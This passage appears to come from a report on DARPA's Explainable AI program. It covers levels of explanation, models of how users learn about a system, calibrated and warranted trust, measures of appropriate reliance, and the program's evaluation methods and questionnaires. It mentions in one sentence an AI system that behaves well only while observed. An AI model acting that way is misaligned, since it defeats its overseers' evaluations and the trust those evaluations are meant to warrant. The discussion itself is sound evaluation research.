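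| Level | What the system offers the user |
|---|---|
| 1. Null | No explanation |
| 2. Features | Heat maps, boxes or words that mark what the system analysed |
| 3. Successes | Examples of the system producing decisions or recommendations |
| 4. Mechanisms | A general description of how the system works |
| 5. AI reasoning | A view of its decision rules, its goals or how it weighs evidence |
| 6. Failures | Examples of its mistakes |
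| 7. Comparisons | Analogies, or contrasts between what it did and what it would have done in another case |
| 8. Diagnoses of failures | Reasons for its mistakes, or a chance to provoke mistakes and work out the reasons |

A heat map is a coloured overlay on an image that marks the regions with the most influence on a decision. Many explainable systems of the period stopped at this second level. More surprisingly, examples of the system's mistakes rank above a view of its reasoning, even though the examples contain no account of causes. That ranking makes sense if the purpose of an explanation is to help someone predict where a system will fail, rather than to describe the system.

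Mueller and colleagues expected higher levels to generally give users more to reason with, but did not claim that they always work better. The levels rank the kind of material, not its accuracy, so a misleading heat map would sit at the same level as a faithful one.

XAITK's *Psychological Models of Explanatory Reasoning*, a list of the team's contributions, includes the Stakeholder Playbook, which helps developers tailor explanations to different groups. The psychologists had found that trainers need to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works, and that some people need to understand it well enough to explain it to someone else. DARPA had told bidders in its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that the user would be an expert in the subject but not in machine learning, and that explanations did not need to be tailored to the user's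 expertise. This made the developers' work easier, but it is hard to reconcile with the team's view that an explanation depends on what its recipient already knows.

Some of the tools did not require the AI system to generate explanations. The team wrote a guide to creating "Cognitive Tutorials", lessons that teach people about an AI system, and built a program called CXAI in which users share and discuss their own explanations. Mueller and Klein had argued in 2011 that people should learn about intelligent software by watching it succeed and fail, particularly near the limits of its competence. Training of this kind would have suited the Patriot crews. An experienced instructor can also supply much of what ranks highest on the Scorecard, which weakens the case for treating explanation as mainly a problem for machine-learning researchers.

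### The computational model

The planned model for predicting how effective explanations would be did not work out. By 2021 the program's managers had concluded that developing computational models was "a bridge too far", although they credited the team with a deep understanding of the subject and useful descriptive models. The literature review had already indicated why the task would be hard. DARPA had asked for a model built from existing theories, but the team had found none that made strong predictions. If an explanation's effect also depends on the user's knowledge, goals and situation, a program that analyzes only the explanation lacks most of the information it needs to predict that effect.

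The team's attempt came in November 2020, about eighteen months after the delivery date in DARPA's schedule. *Development of a computational model of explanation to support Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mueller, 2020) described a mathematical model of how a user learns about a complex system. The model combined two kinds of learning, which Mueller linked to System 1 and System 2, psychologists' names for intuitive and deliberate thinking.

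On the intuitive level, the user gradually adjusts a mental model in response to feedback. Mueller drew here on research into how people learn categories, including a 1988 model by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower. In models of that type, the learner gives each cue a weight, adds up the weights of the cues that are present to make a prediction, and then corrects the weights by a fraction of the error:

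change in weight = learning rate × (actual outcome − prediction)

Suppose an operator starts with no expectation that shade will make a drone miss people, so the weight for shade is 0. The drone then misses someone in the shade, which counts as an outcome of 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, the weight rises to 0.2. It rises to 0.36 after a second miss and to about 0.49 after a third, which means the operator only half expects the drone to miss the next person in the shade.

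The deliberate level covers building a mental model, rearranging it and testing hypotheses about it. For this, Mueller drew on knowledge spaces, a theory that Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced in 1985. The theory represents what a person knows as a set of items and specifies which sets are possible when some items depend on others. For example, an operator might learn that the drone finds people by their contrast with the background, that shade reduces contrast, and that the drone will therefore miss people in shade. If understanding the conclusion requires both premises, only five of the eight combinations can occur: none of the three items, either premise alone, both premises, or all three items.

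The two levels together show what an explanation is for. One sentence about contrast can immediately reorganize what an operator knows and prevent several failed searches. But it works only if the operator already knows that shade reduces contrast, and anyone who doesn't needs a different explanation. To predict an explanation's effect, the model would have to start from an estimate of what each user knows.

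Mueller presented the model as a way to understand what explanations various AI systems need, a more modest aim than forecasting the results of eleven developer teams. The team did produce a computational cognitive model, which is included in the program's toolkit. But DARPA did not get a program that could score an explanation in advance, and developers still had to test their explanations on people.

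### From explanation to appropriate use

A diagram filled much of the role that DARPA had intended for the computational model. The team drew it to show how an explanation was supposed to help a user, from the explanation through the user's mental model and performance to appropriate trust and then appropriate use. The evaluator used the diagram to decide what to measure.

The user first receives some instruction and forms a rough mental model of the task and the system. Suppose an operator is using a drone to look for a missing walker. The drone reports that a stretch of woodland is empty, and the display shades the areas where the image was too dark for a confident result. Independent judges can rate this explanation against the checklist, and users can rate how satisfying they find it. The two ratings may differ, since a user may be satisfied with a clear explanation that leaves a lot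 out.

The explanation then changes the operator's mental model, and the operator concludes that "empty" means little under dense trees. Researchers can test this by asking the operator to predict what the drone will report in a new place, including cases where it will be wrong.

A better mental model should improve performance so that, for example, the operator sends a ground party into the trees and finds the walker sooner. Mueller and colleagues wanted researchers to measure how well the person and the system performed together, because an explanation can slow a task down but make success more likely. Gunning and Aha acknowledged that performance might fall instead.

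The operator next develops appropriate trust, trusting the drone over open ground and doubting it under trees. The team's publications differ slightly on where this trust comes from. Hoffman and colleagues described a good mental model as leading to both appropriate trust and good performance, while Gunning and Aha described performance as contributing to trust. If trust depends on performance, reading an explanation before a mission will not be enough, and operators will also need to see how their decisions turned out.

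The last step, and the outcome DARPA wanted, is appropriate use. On the next search, the operator sends the drone over the open hillside and people into the woods.

Hoffman and colleagues offered the sequence as a hypothesis, and every step in it could fail. An operator might understand the drone perfectly but have no ground party to send. Good results would not show that understanding had produced them, because the display might only have made the operator slow down and look at the video again. The team's own review included evidence that understanding does not always lead to appropriate trust. It quoted a 2003 paper in which Dzindolet and colleagues reported that people who knew why a decision aid might err trusted it and relied on it more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

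In 2023, two years after the program ended, members of the team condensed its lessons into twelve principles for designing and evaluating explainable systems. The first is that all explanation involves self-explanation. They wrote that this required rethinking the original diagram, which reflected a computer scientist's view of a machine generating an explanation and delivering it to a user. In their revised version, self-explanation and performance form a loop in which the operator acts, sees what happens, revises the mental model and acts again.

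Most of the other principles follow from that change. Explaining is a form of exploration, so users should be able to try their own cases. Explanation continues over many sessions, especially if the system keeps learning. People want explanations mainly when something surprises them or when they have a particular goal, and may ignore them at other times. Contrasts help, such as showing what the system would have done if one detail had been different. Evaluations should use realistic tasks and representative users, and include interviews to find out what users were thinking. An explanation that appears automatically beside every recommendation, as in Gunning's slides for the analyst, satisfies few of these principles.

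### The charge of redefining the problem

Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues wrote in *Explaining Explaining* that explainable-AI researchers "hedge the explainability problem by redefining" the word, and cited both Gunning and the psychology team's literature review. They argued that the field produces rationales after the fact instead of trying to explain how systems arrive at their outputs. Quoting a 2021 article on health care, they wrote that these rationales "are not necessarily the actual reasons" behind a prediction.

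This description of DARPA's program is too sweeping, since Charles River's experiments tried to find actual causes, but it fits the "rationalize" passage well. It also identifies a real risk in the psychologists' definition, under which a false account would count as an explanation if it helped a user through a set of tasks, but a true one that baffled the user would not.

In 2021, Mueller and colleagues responded to calls for transparency by arguing that making a system's algorithms visible "can never be enough", because a user may look at them and still not understand how the system works. They said users also need contrasts, examples, general descriptions and a way to test their own ideas. Hoffman, a member of the team, had complained in his 2019 slides that most developers' focus on local explanations did not address what he saw as the core problem, robust and context-sensitive reasoning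 about the world.

Nirenburg and colleagues proposed a different kind of system, which reasons with explicit concepts and uses machine learning only where nobody needs an explanation. In their demonstration, two simulated robots search an apartment for lost keys while on-screen panels show their plans and reasoning in readable sentences. The panels leave out what machine learning controls, including how the robots move through a room. The approach avoids the problem of explaining learned models instead of solving it, so it would not help an analyst whose video classifier is a deep network.

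The psychologists' reply shows that a faithful account is not enough, but their own checklist implies that faithfulness still matters. Their strongest protection against false explanations was to ask users to predict what the system would do, because a person with a false idea of a system will eventually predict wrongly. This test works only if it includes cases where the false idea and the true one lead to different predictions. An operator who believes that a drone avoids walls, when it actually avoids dark shapes, will predict correctly at every site where the only dark shapes are walls.

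## What appropriate trust, reliance and teaming mean

An operator may believe that a drone avoids walls when it actually avoids dark shapes. That operator will trust the drone near a white wall and may lose it. DARPA wanted users to have appropriate trust, which would include doubting the drone at that wall. The idea came from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in that field had examined autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls for decades before DARPA turned to learned models.

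### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by the University of Iowa engineers Lee and See, defined trust as an attitude. A person who trusts an agent, human or machine, expects it to help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as sending a drone or acting on its report.

Lee and See placed trust and reliance in a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator who believes that a drone did well in trials comes to trust it, plans to use it on the next search, and then launches it. Any of these steps can fail. The operator may trust the drone but have no time to launch it, or may trust their own eyes more. People also rely on things they do not trust. *Appropriate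 Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option. Researchers can record trust with a questionnaire, but they have to watch people make decisions to observe reliance.

Some definitions of trust blur this line. The most widely used one at the time of the review equated trust with a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is close to an intention. Lee and See kept trust separate from intention so that researchers would not confuse its effects with those of workload or self-confidence. They also quoted the sociologist Bernard Barber, who in 1983 distinguished between expecting someone to perform a role competently and expecting them to put other people's interests before their own. Patients, for example, expect both from a doctor. DARPA's questions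 about when a system succeeds or fails concern competence.

Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that trust exists only when the user perceives a risk. On their account, asking people whether they trust a system on a trivial task does not measure trust.

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two opposite failures of reliance, misuse and disuse, and Lee and See adopted the terms. Misuse means relying on automation when it is not up to the task. After the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew kept relying on it and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Disuse means rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers. The Patriot crews' unquestioning use of their system was misuse, and the military's neglect of working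 automation, which the Defense Science Board criticised in 2012, was disuse.

Later researchers often call misuse "overreliance" and disuse "underreliance", as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) do in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. In experiments, the newer terms usually refer to single decisions, so following one piece of wrong advice is overreliance even if the person generally uses the system sensibly.

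### Calibration, resolution and specificity

A person's trust in a system is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) traces this idea to a 1987 paper by Bonnie Muir, an early researcher on trust in machines. A person overtrusts a system when their trust exceeds its capability.

Appropriate trust requires more than calibration on average. Suppose a drone finds 95% of missing walkers on open ground and 20% of those under trees, and walkers are equally likely to be in either place, so it finds 57.5% overall. An operator who expects it to find 57.5% everywhere is right on average but trusts it too little in the open and too much under trees. Lee and See used the term resolution for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and this operator's trust has none. Another operator who expects the drone to find 75% in the open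 and nobody under trees has good resolution but underrates it in both places.

Trust should also be specific to the right part of the system. An operator whose trust has high functional specificity might trust a drone's navigation but doubt its vision. Trust with high temporal specificity changes as conditions change, for example by falling when the camera lens fogs up and recovering when it clears.

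These distinctions explain why DARPA wanted users to know when a system succeeds and fails, not only how often. Jacovi and Miller gave the example of a model that is right only half the time. If an explanation shows which kinds of cases the model tends to get right, users can trust it in those cases, even though its overall accuracy has not changed. In an extreme case, a classifier with two possible labels might always be right by day and always wrong by night. An analyst who knew this could accept the daytime labels and reverse the nighttime ones.

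Lee and See wrote that trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex for people to understand completely. In their view, trust partly substitutes for understanding, whereas DARPA expected understanding to produce the right trust. The two views are compatible if the understanding is partial. For example, an operator who knows that the drone needs contrast to detect people understands very little of its neural network, but knows enough to distrust it in the woods.

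### Justified trust and justified mistrust

The program's psychology team classified trust in a way that allowed mistrust to count as a success. According to Hoffman and colleagues, users always trust a computer system in some ways and mistrust it in others, and either attitude can be justified or unjustified. For the drone, the four combinations are as follows.

| | The drone performs well here | The drone performs badly here |
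|---|---|---|
| The operator trusts it | Justified trust: accepts "nobody here" on an open hillside | Unjustified trust: accepts "nobody here" in dense woods |
| The operator mistrusts it | Unjustified mistrust: sends people to search the hillside again | Justified mistrust: sends people to search the woods |

The same operator can be in all four positions in one day, on different tasks. A single trust score would therefore be hard to interpret, because a rise could come from either cell in the top row. Mueller and colleagues concluded that a good explanation should not be expected simply to raise trust. Justified mistrust is an equally good result, because the user then knows which jobs not to give the machine. They also warned that the features that make an explanation persuasive can convince people that a system is trustworthy when it is not.

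In the earlier literature, Lee and See used "distrust" to mean trust that falls short of what the system can do, which is always a mistake, whereas the psychology team's "mistrust" can be correct. A finding that explanations increased distrust could therefore be good or bad depending on which sense the researcher means, so anyone comparing studies has to check.

The team also described trusting as a continuing exploration, in which people keep testing where a system can and cannot help, and rejected the idea that a user should reach the right level of trust and stay there. In one possible course sketched by Hoffman and colleagues, a sceptical user receives a good explanation and justifiably comes to trust the system. Then the system misclassifies something that no human would get wrong, and the user starts to doubt all its classifications, including the sound ones. Further explanations and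 more experience bring the user back to appropriate trust. A single measurement could fall at any of these stages, so the team recommended measuring trust repeatedly.

Exploration also has to cover situations in which a system works as intended but should not be trusted. For example, a drone might be designed to report a person only when its confidence is at least 90%. If it detects a half-buried climber with 70% confidence, it will follow that rule and report nothing. An operator who checks only for malfunctions will not discover that the drone can leave people unreported in this way.

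### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental studies and found three ways of measuring it.

Ten of the studies took what the review calls the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final answer. Another ten took the appropriateness view, which also includes what the user would have answered alone. The remaining two took the dominance view, which concerns whether the technology's influence on the user was beneficial or harmful. The labels can conflict, since a user who gives up a wrong answer for right advice shows "correct AI reliance" under the appropriateness view but "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view.

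Schemmer and colleagues introduced the appropriateness view because agreement can look like reliance. If an analyst and a system both label an image correctly, the analyst may have ignored the system altogether. Their method therefore has the user answer first, see the advice, and then answer again. It leaves out the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, and computes two ratios from the rest:

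relative AI reliance = times the user switched to right advice ÷ times the user was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times the user kept a right answer ÷ times the user was right and the advice was wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. An invented example shows why both are necessary. An analyst and a system each decide whether 100 images contain a vehicle. They are both right about 60 images and both wrong about 10. Only the system is right about another 20, and only the analyst is right about the remaining 10. Alone, the system would get 80 right and the analyst 70. Assume that the analyst never changes an answer that the system agrees with, so only the 30 disagreements can affect the result.

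| Explanation | Switched to right advice | Kept a right answer | All switches | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 20 (0.6) | 7 of 10 (0.7) | 15 of 30 | 79 |
| Persuasive | 18 of 20 (0.9) | 2 of 10 (0.2) | 26 of 30 | 80 |
| Informative | 16 of 20 (0.8) | 8 of 10 (0.8) | 18 of 30 | 84 |

The persuasive explanation makes the analyst follow the system more often whether it is right or wrong. Reliance rises from 15 switches to 26. The analyst gains six right answers by accepting more good advice but loses five by accepting more bad advice, so accuracy rises by one image while overreliance grows from 3 cases in 10 to 8 in 10. If a study reported only reliance and accuracy, the explanation would look like a success despite the increase in overreliance.

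That small gain depends on the mix of images. Suppose conditions change so that the system alone is right on 10 images and the analyst alone is right on 20, while the analyst's two ratios stay the same. With no explanation, the analyst gets 80 right. With the persuasive explanation the total falls to 73, and with the informative one it is still 84. DARPA expected the data reaching its analysts to drift like this.

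The traditional count obscures much of the difference. With no explanation, the analyst's final answer matches the correct advice in 72 of 80 cases, or 90%, but the analyst already had the right answer in 60 of those 72.

Real explanations can also have uneven effects. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that example-based explanations raised the first ratio compared with feature-based ones, but lowered the second compared with no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations slightly raised overall appropriate reliance without measurably helping people tell right advice from wrong.

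This method may change how carefully people think, because they have to commit to an answer before seeing the system's recommendation. An analyst at work would normally see the recommendation before forming an opinion. Twenty of the 22 studies in the 2026 review used a procedure with more than one step, so much of the evidence on appropriate reliance comes from people who had already given their own answer.

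### What teaming adds

DARPA's goal statement called the systems "artificially intelligent partners" and said that users should "effectively manage" them. "Partners" and "manage" suggest different relationships. A manager assigns work, checks it and takes it back when necessary, much as DARPA's analyst and operator do. Partners also adjust to each other, but DARPA's plan included little adjustment by the machine, since bidders did not have to tailor explanations to the user's expertise.

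Managing a machine requires more than trust. Hoffman and colleagues suggested measuring how far a person can achieve the results they intend and how easily they can correct the machine's actions. An operator who knows exactly when a drone will fail has appropriate trust, but if they cannot redirect it in flight, they can prevent the failure only by keeping it on the ground.

Trust and joint performance can also change independently, so each needs its own measure. Mueller and colleagues cited a 1996 study in which Muir and a colleague found that errors could reduce trust without affecting overall performance. For example, an operator might trust a drone less because it lands clumsily, even if it finds every missing walker.

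Joint performance also depends on whether the person and the machine have different strengths. In the example of the 100 images, perfect reliance would produce 90 right answers, more than either could get alone. But suppose the system is right about every image the analyst gets right, plus 10 that the analyst gets wrong. The best possible total is then 80, the same as the system's own score, so the analyst would add nothing even by judging every piece of advice perfectly.

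Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless defined reliance as appropriate only if the person and the system together outperformed either one alone. In the original example, this requires more than 80 right answers, so scores of 79 and 80 fail and only the 84 achieved with the informative explanation passes. This is a useful target for a system's designers, but a harsh standard for a user who has nothing to add to the system's answers. It also differs from the ordinary meaning of appropriate reliance, which concerns how well someone responds to advice.

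Teaming could also help with the 10 images that both get wrong. Relying on the advice more or less cannot correct these errors, because the advice matches the user's own answer. An explanation might correct them, for example by marking a shadow that the analyst had overlooked and then recognises as a truck's. Schemmer and colleagues regarded such cases as collaboration rather than reliance and left them out of their ratios, so an evaluation that used only the two ratios would miss this benefit of teaming.

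### Trust at the right level for the wrong reason

Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time and an analyst expects that, but only because the display looks expensive. The analyst's trust is calibrated by accident. If a software update lowers the classifier's accuracy to 60%, the analyst will still expect 80% because the display looks the same.

Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. In a similar example of theirs, a large budget pays for both a good interface and a good model. The interface is then a sign of the model's quality but doesn't cause it, and trust that comes from the interface is unwarranted, even if the model never lets the user down. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

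Jacovi and Miller proposed an experiment to distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust. Researchers measure a user's trust, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. Warranted trust should change with the system, but the experiment would have to let users see new results. Someone who trusted the system because of careful tests last month would not react if it were secretly made worse today, even though their reasons for trusting it were good.

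DARPA's notion of appropriate trust does not clearly settle this case. If it means only that trust matches performance, the analyst with the expensive display trusts the system appropriately. Hoffman and colleagues on the psychology team had a stricter aim, because they wanted users to know why to trust a system as well as when.

### A system that has not yet failed

An operator has good reason to trust a drone that has completed 100 flights without an accident, but a drone that crashes on 3% of flights would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). This calculation also assumes that future flights resemble past ones. If every wall so far has been dark, the record can't show whether the drone avoids walls or only dark shapes.

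Jacovi and Miller call this kind of trust extrinsic because it comes from the system's behaviour, whereas intrinsic trust comes from its reasoning. Extrinsic trust is in effect trust in the evaluation. It is warranted only if passing the evaluation requires being able to do what users will later depend on. A system that behaved well only while observed would also violate this condition.

One of the two ratios, relative self-reliance, also can't be calculated for a system that has never erred, because it divides by the number of times the advice was wrong and the user was right, which is zero. Researchers then can't distinguish an analyst who would catch the first error from one who would accept anything. They can solve this problem by supplying errors. Schemmer and colleagues had a program that was 86% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, but selected reviews so that its advice was wrong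 half the time. This gave them enough errors to count, but it also gave participants a much less accurate adviser than the original program, and people may become warier when they see more mistakes.

### A user who cannot check the answer

Some users cannot tell good advice from bad in a particular case. The errors may follow no pattern, or the user may lack the expertise to recognise one. Jacovi and Miller pointed out that even a simple, fully readable model will not give laypeople intrinsic trust in an expert task if they don't know what good reasoning looks like. They can still trust the system because experts have examined it, as patients trust a doctor who cites respected studies they could not follow themselves.

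For this user, the most accurate policy can look like extreme overreliance. In the original example of 100 images, if the analyst cannot tell which of the 30 disagreements the system has right, ignoring the system every time gives 70 right answers, following it in a random half of the disagreements gives 75 on average, and always following it gives 80. Under the best policy, the analyst accepts wrong advice in all 10 cases where the analyst was right at first, so relative self-reliance is zero. The policy also fails Schemmer and colleagues' performance standard, because 80 is no better than the system alone. They acknowledged that when all errors are random, people should always follow whichever is better on average, the person or the system, and they limited their own approach to settings where many errors have a pattern.

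A count of overreliance measures how often people accepted wrong advice, not whether they could have recognized it as wrong. An explanation can help by giving the user something to check, such as the lowered tailgate in the analyst's video. If the explanation is only a fluent statement that the scene resembles others in the training data, the analyst can't judge the advice any better than before and may feel more confident in it.

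In other cases there is no agreed right answer. An operator who takes a drone's advice and searches the valley first may never learn whether the ridge would have been better. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers had developed their measures mostly on classification tasks with known answers, and that the measures may not suit systems that generate text or images. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) raises the same difficulty for personal and moral advice. To use either ratio in such cases, researchers must first decide what counts as right.

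## How the program measured whether explanations worked

DARPA needed measurements that would suit eleven different systems, including drone controllers, game-playing programs and video classifiers. In the solicitation, DARPA called measuring explanation effectiveness "a research challenge in its own right" and asked each developer team to propose a measurement scheme for the first phase. It also gave the teams a list of possible measures to start from.

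### What the program planned to measure

The 2016 list had five headings. Gunning and Aha published a revised version in 2019, after the Naval Research Laboratory and the psychology team worked on it.

| 2016 heading | Items under it | Nearest category in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Users' ratings of how clear and how useful the explanation is | Explanation satisfaction: users' ratings of completeness, usefulness, accuracy and satisfaction |
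| Mental model | Understanding single decisions; understanding the overall model; judging its strengths and weaknesses; predicting what it will do; predicting how to intervene | Mental model understanding: understanding the system and predicting its behaviour in new situations |
| Task performance | Whether the explanation improves the user's decisions and performance; artificial tasks that test understanding | User task performance: success at the tasks the system supports |
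| Trust assessment | "Appropriate future use and trust" | Appropriate trust and reliance: knowing when to trust the system and when not to |
| Correctability (extra credit) | Identifying errors; correcting them and continuing to train the system | None |
| None | None | Explanation goodness: how well the explanation meets set criteria |
| None | None | Model performance: accuracy compared with the best non-explainable systems |

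DARPA had always planned to measure a model's accuracy, but it left accuracy off this list in 2016. Adding it in 2019 made it easier to notice when a team had produced a clear explanation by accepting a worse model. The measure of explanation goodness came from the psychology team's checklist for independent judges.

Appropriate trust was one of the program's main aims, but DARPA's 2016 list of measures had only one item for it and five for the mental model. That item combined trust with future use, and DARPA did not specify how to measure either. The 2019 description is clearer, but it covers only what users know. A tired operator may know that a drone is unreliable under trees and still accept its report.

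The list no longer included correctability or the user's prediction of how to intervene. That left only the general category of task performance to cover DARPA's aim that users manage AI systems effectively.

Neither list had pass marks. Hoffman and colleagues distinguished a measure, which is a scale, from a metric, which is a threshold on that scale. In their example, a success rate below 90% might be a bad sign for a carpal tunnel surgeon, but 90% would be extraordinary for a spinal surgeon. In their view, thresholds have to come from policy. An experiment might show that explanations raised analysts' accuracy from 70% to 75%, but someone who knew the mission would have to decide whether 75% was good enough.

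### The four experimental conditions

Gunning and Aha described four conditions for the developers' experiments:

- Without explanation: people use the explainable system, but it gives them no explanations.
- With explanation: the same system explains every recommendation, decision and action.
- Partial explanation: the system leaves out some features of its explanations.
- Control: people use a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself.

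People get no explanations in either the control condition or the "without explanation" condition, but they work with a different model in each. This matters because a team may have lost some accuracy by changing its model to make it explainable. Suppose analysts label 80% of clips correctly with the control system and 76% with the explainable system when it gives no explanations. They reach 82% with only a heat map and 83% with full explanations. Full explanations add seven points, six of which analysts gain from the heat map alone. A team that left out the control condition would report that seven-point gain, even though the new system is only three points better than what the analysts could have used already.

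With random assignment and enough participants, researchers can attribute the seven points to the explanations, but not necessarily to better understanding. The design has no group that receives false or irrelevant explanations, a gap like the one Mueller and colleagues found in earlier experiments. The partial explanations are not a substitute, because they omit information without adding anything false.

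None of the four conditions has people work without the system, either, so researchers cannot tell whether people do better with it than without it. They also cannot calculate the two reliance ratios that Schemmer and colleagues later proposed, which require the user's own answer before any advice. Teams could add these steps, since the laboratory offered its framework as a template.

### Who tested the systems, and on what

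DARPA planned three levels of testing. Developers would run fully automated tests as often as they liked, tests on Mechanical Turk perhaps once a month, and more intensive studies, with people doing complex tasks, once a year. The automated and Mechanical Turk tests would let a team discard poor explanations early, provided that explanations that did poorly in them would also do poorly in the yearly studies.

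Studies with human participants also needed ethical approval. An institutional review board, a local committee that protects research participants, examined each plan. A Defense Department office then reviewed the plan and the board's findings. DARPA had expected the evaluator to obtain these approvals, supply participants and analyse the results in the second phase, but the program's researchers designed and ran the user studies themselves.

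In November 2017, DARPA was still considering which common problems to use in the program's second phase. The candidates included answering questions about films, recognising activities in video, playing StarCraft II and flying a simulated drone. DARPA later dropped the idea of common problems. The program's managers explained in 2021 that exploring varied approaches across many kinds of problem had proved more valuable.

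That choice let teams work on problems that suited their techniques, but it made the techniques very hard to compare. If one team's explanations improve driving decisions by five points and another's improve X-ray reading by eight, the difference may come entirely from the tasks. It might have helped to count how many practice cases a user needs to reach a set standard, as Hoffman and colleagues had suggested. They thought this could put different systems on a "level playing field", although the count would still depend on how hard each task was and where researchers set the standard.

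For the program's final year, Eric Vorm's evaluation team at the laboratory developed the explanation scoring system, which numerically rated how well a research team had designed its user study. The rating covered the task and subject area, the explanations and their interface, the choice of users, the hypothesis, and how the team collected and analyzed data.

Despite its name, the scoring system rated how carefully a study was done, not how well the explanation worked. A careful study could score well even if it found the explanation useless. The scores could therefore help DARPA decide which results to believe, but not which technique to adopt.

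### Finding out what users understand

Hoffman and colleagues listed eleven ways to elicit a person's mental model. They wanted methods that were quick and produced data that researchers could easily score.

In a prediction task, users see a new case and say what the system will do. The team recommended also asking users how confident they are and why they expect that result. Their reasons can show that a correct prediction was a lucky guess, as it would be for the operator who thinks the drone avoids walls.

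The choice of cases can easily distort the score. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of pictures correctly. Someone who knows nothing about the classifier, but can recognise what is in the pictures, will still predict 90% of its labels by naming what they see. Researchers therefore need plenty of cases that the system gets wrong. Hoffman and colleagues suggested examining typical and atypical cases separately.

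In *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a journal version of its report, the team praised a series of experiments with a strategy game in which two software agents competed. Participants watched a replay that paused every few decisions. They predicted an agent's next action, watched what happened, described it, and explained why they thought the agent would act that way. In one experiment they also described what they saw as errors in the agent's reasoning. This method takes longer than a multiple-choice test, but it gives researchers a record of how people arrived at their predictions.

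In glitch detection, researchers give users an explanation that contains deliberate mistakes and ask them to find what is wrong. For example, an explanation might state that a drone finds people by their body heat when it actually uses an ordinary camera. An operator who accepts this will expect the drone to work at night. The method is good at revealing oversimplified beliefs, but researchers have to plant the mistakes, so they will mostly find misunderstandings they already suspected.

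In a self-explanation task, also called teach-back, users explain the system in their own words. Researchers can break the answer into statements and compare them with an expert's. Hoffman and colleagues illustrated this with a three-sentence explanation of a car's cruise control, which they divided into ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions, such as "the control unit calculates car speed". A user who gives three of the six propositions has a mental model that is 50% complete by this count. The count does not penalise false statements, so researchers have to record those separately.

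Self-explanation can also improve the mental model it is used to measure, because people who have to explain a system may notice gaps in their understanding and fill them. If researchers set the task halfway through an experiment, they may be giving participants extra training.

Different methods can produce different results. The team cited a 2002 study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting its behavior, and an older study in which people could run a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. The team therefore advised researchers to use more than one method.

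It also suggested that researchers could examine the mental models of 10 to 12 participants and, if better mental models went with better performance, measure only performance in later studies. The team acknowledged that this link was a hypothesis, and a dozen people are too few to establish it. Even with no real link, a study of 12 participants would show a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in ten by chance.

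The psychologists added a curiosity checklist, a measure that DARPA's framework did not include. Users who ask for an explanation tick their reasons, such as being surprised by what the system did or wanting to know what it will do next. The team worried that explanations could suppress curiosity by overwhelming people with detail or leaving no room for questions, and that users would then keep a flawed mental model.

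### Rating the explanations

The team wrote two similar questionnaires for rating explanations. The goodness checklist, for independent judges, has seven yes-or-no items. Users fill in the satisfaction scale after working with the system. They rate their agreement with eight statements from 1 to 5, so the total runs from 8 to 40. The statements are that the explanation:

- lets the user understand how the tool works
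- is satisfying
- has sufficient detail
- seems complete
- tells the user how to use the tool
- is useful to the user's goals
- shows how accurate the tool is
- lets the user judge when to trust the tool and when not to

Both questionnaires include an item on whether the explanation shows how accurate the tool is. In the versions Hoffman and colleagues published in 2018, neither has an item on whether the explanation itself is accurate, but the checklist on the program's toolkit website does. In 2023 the team added a warning that people may feel satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

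### How well the satisfaction scale held up

Hoffman and colleagues first checked whether the scale had the right content. At a DARPA meeting of explainable-AI researchers, 35 people voted on whether each of nine candidate statements was essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or not necessary. Three of the voters identified as psychologists and one as a test pilot, the closest match to DARPA's operator.

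The team summarised the votes with the content validity ratio, which C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975:

content validity ratio = 2 × (votes in favour ÷ all votes) − 1

The ratio is 1 if everyone votes in favour of a statement, 0 if half do and −1 if nobody does. Lawshe counted only "essential" as a vote in favour, but the team counted "useful" as well. If four of ten raters call a statement essential, four useful and two unnecessary, Lawshe's method gives −0.2 and the team's gives 0.6.

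The average was 0.43 for both raters with doctorates and those who called themselves researchers, 0.57 for others and 0.60 for computer scientists. The team cited 0.50 as the minimum but accepted the lower figures because its panel was relatively large. A larger panel does justify a lower threshold, but 0.43 is not far above the 0.33 that random answers would produce, since a person ticking boxes at random would choose "essential" or "useful" two-thirds of the time. Many raters found one statement, about irrelevant details, confusing, so the team dropped it, leaving eight.

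The next statistic, Cronbach's alpha, shows how closely the answers to a questionnaire's items rise and fall together. With *k* items, it is:

alpha = *k* ÷ (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances ÷ variance of the total score)

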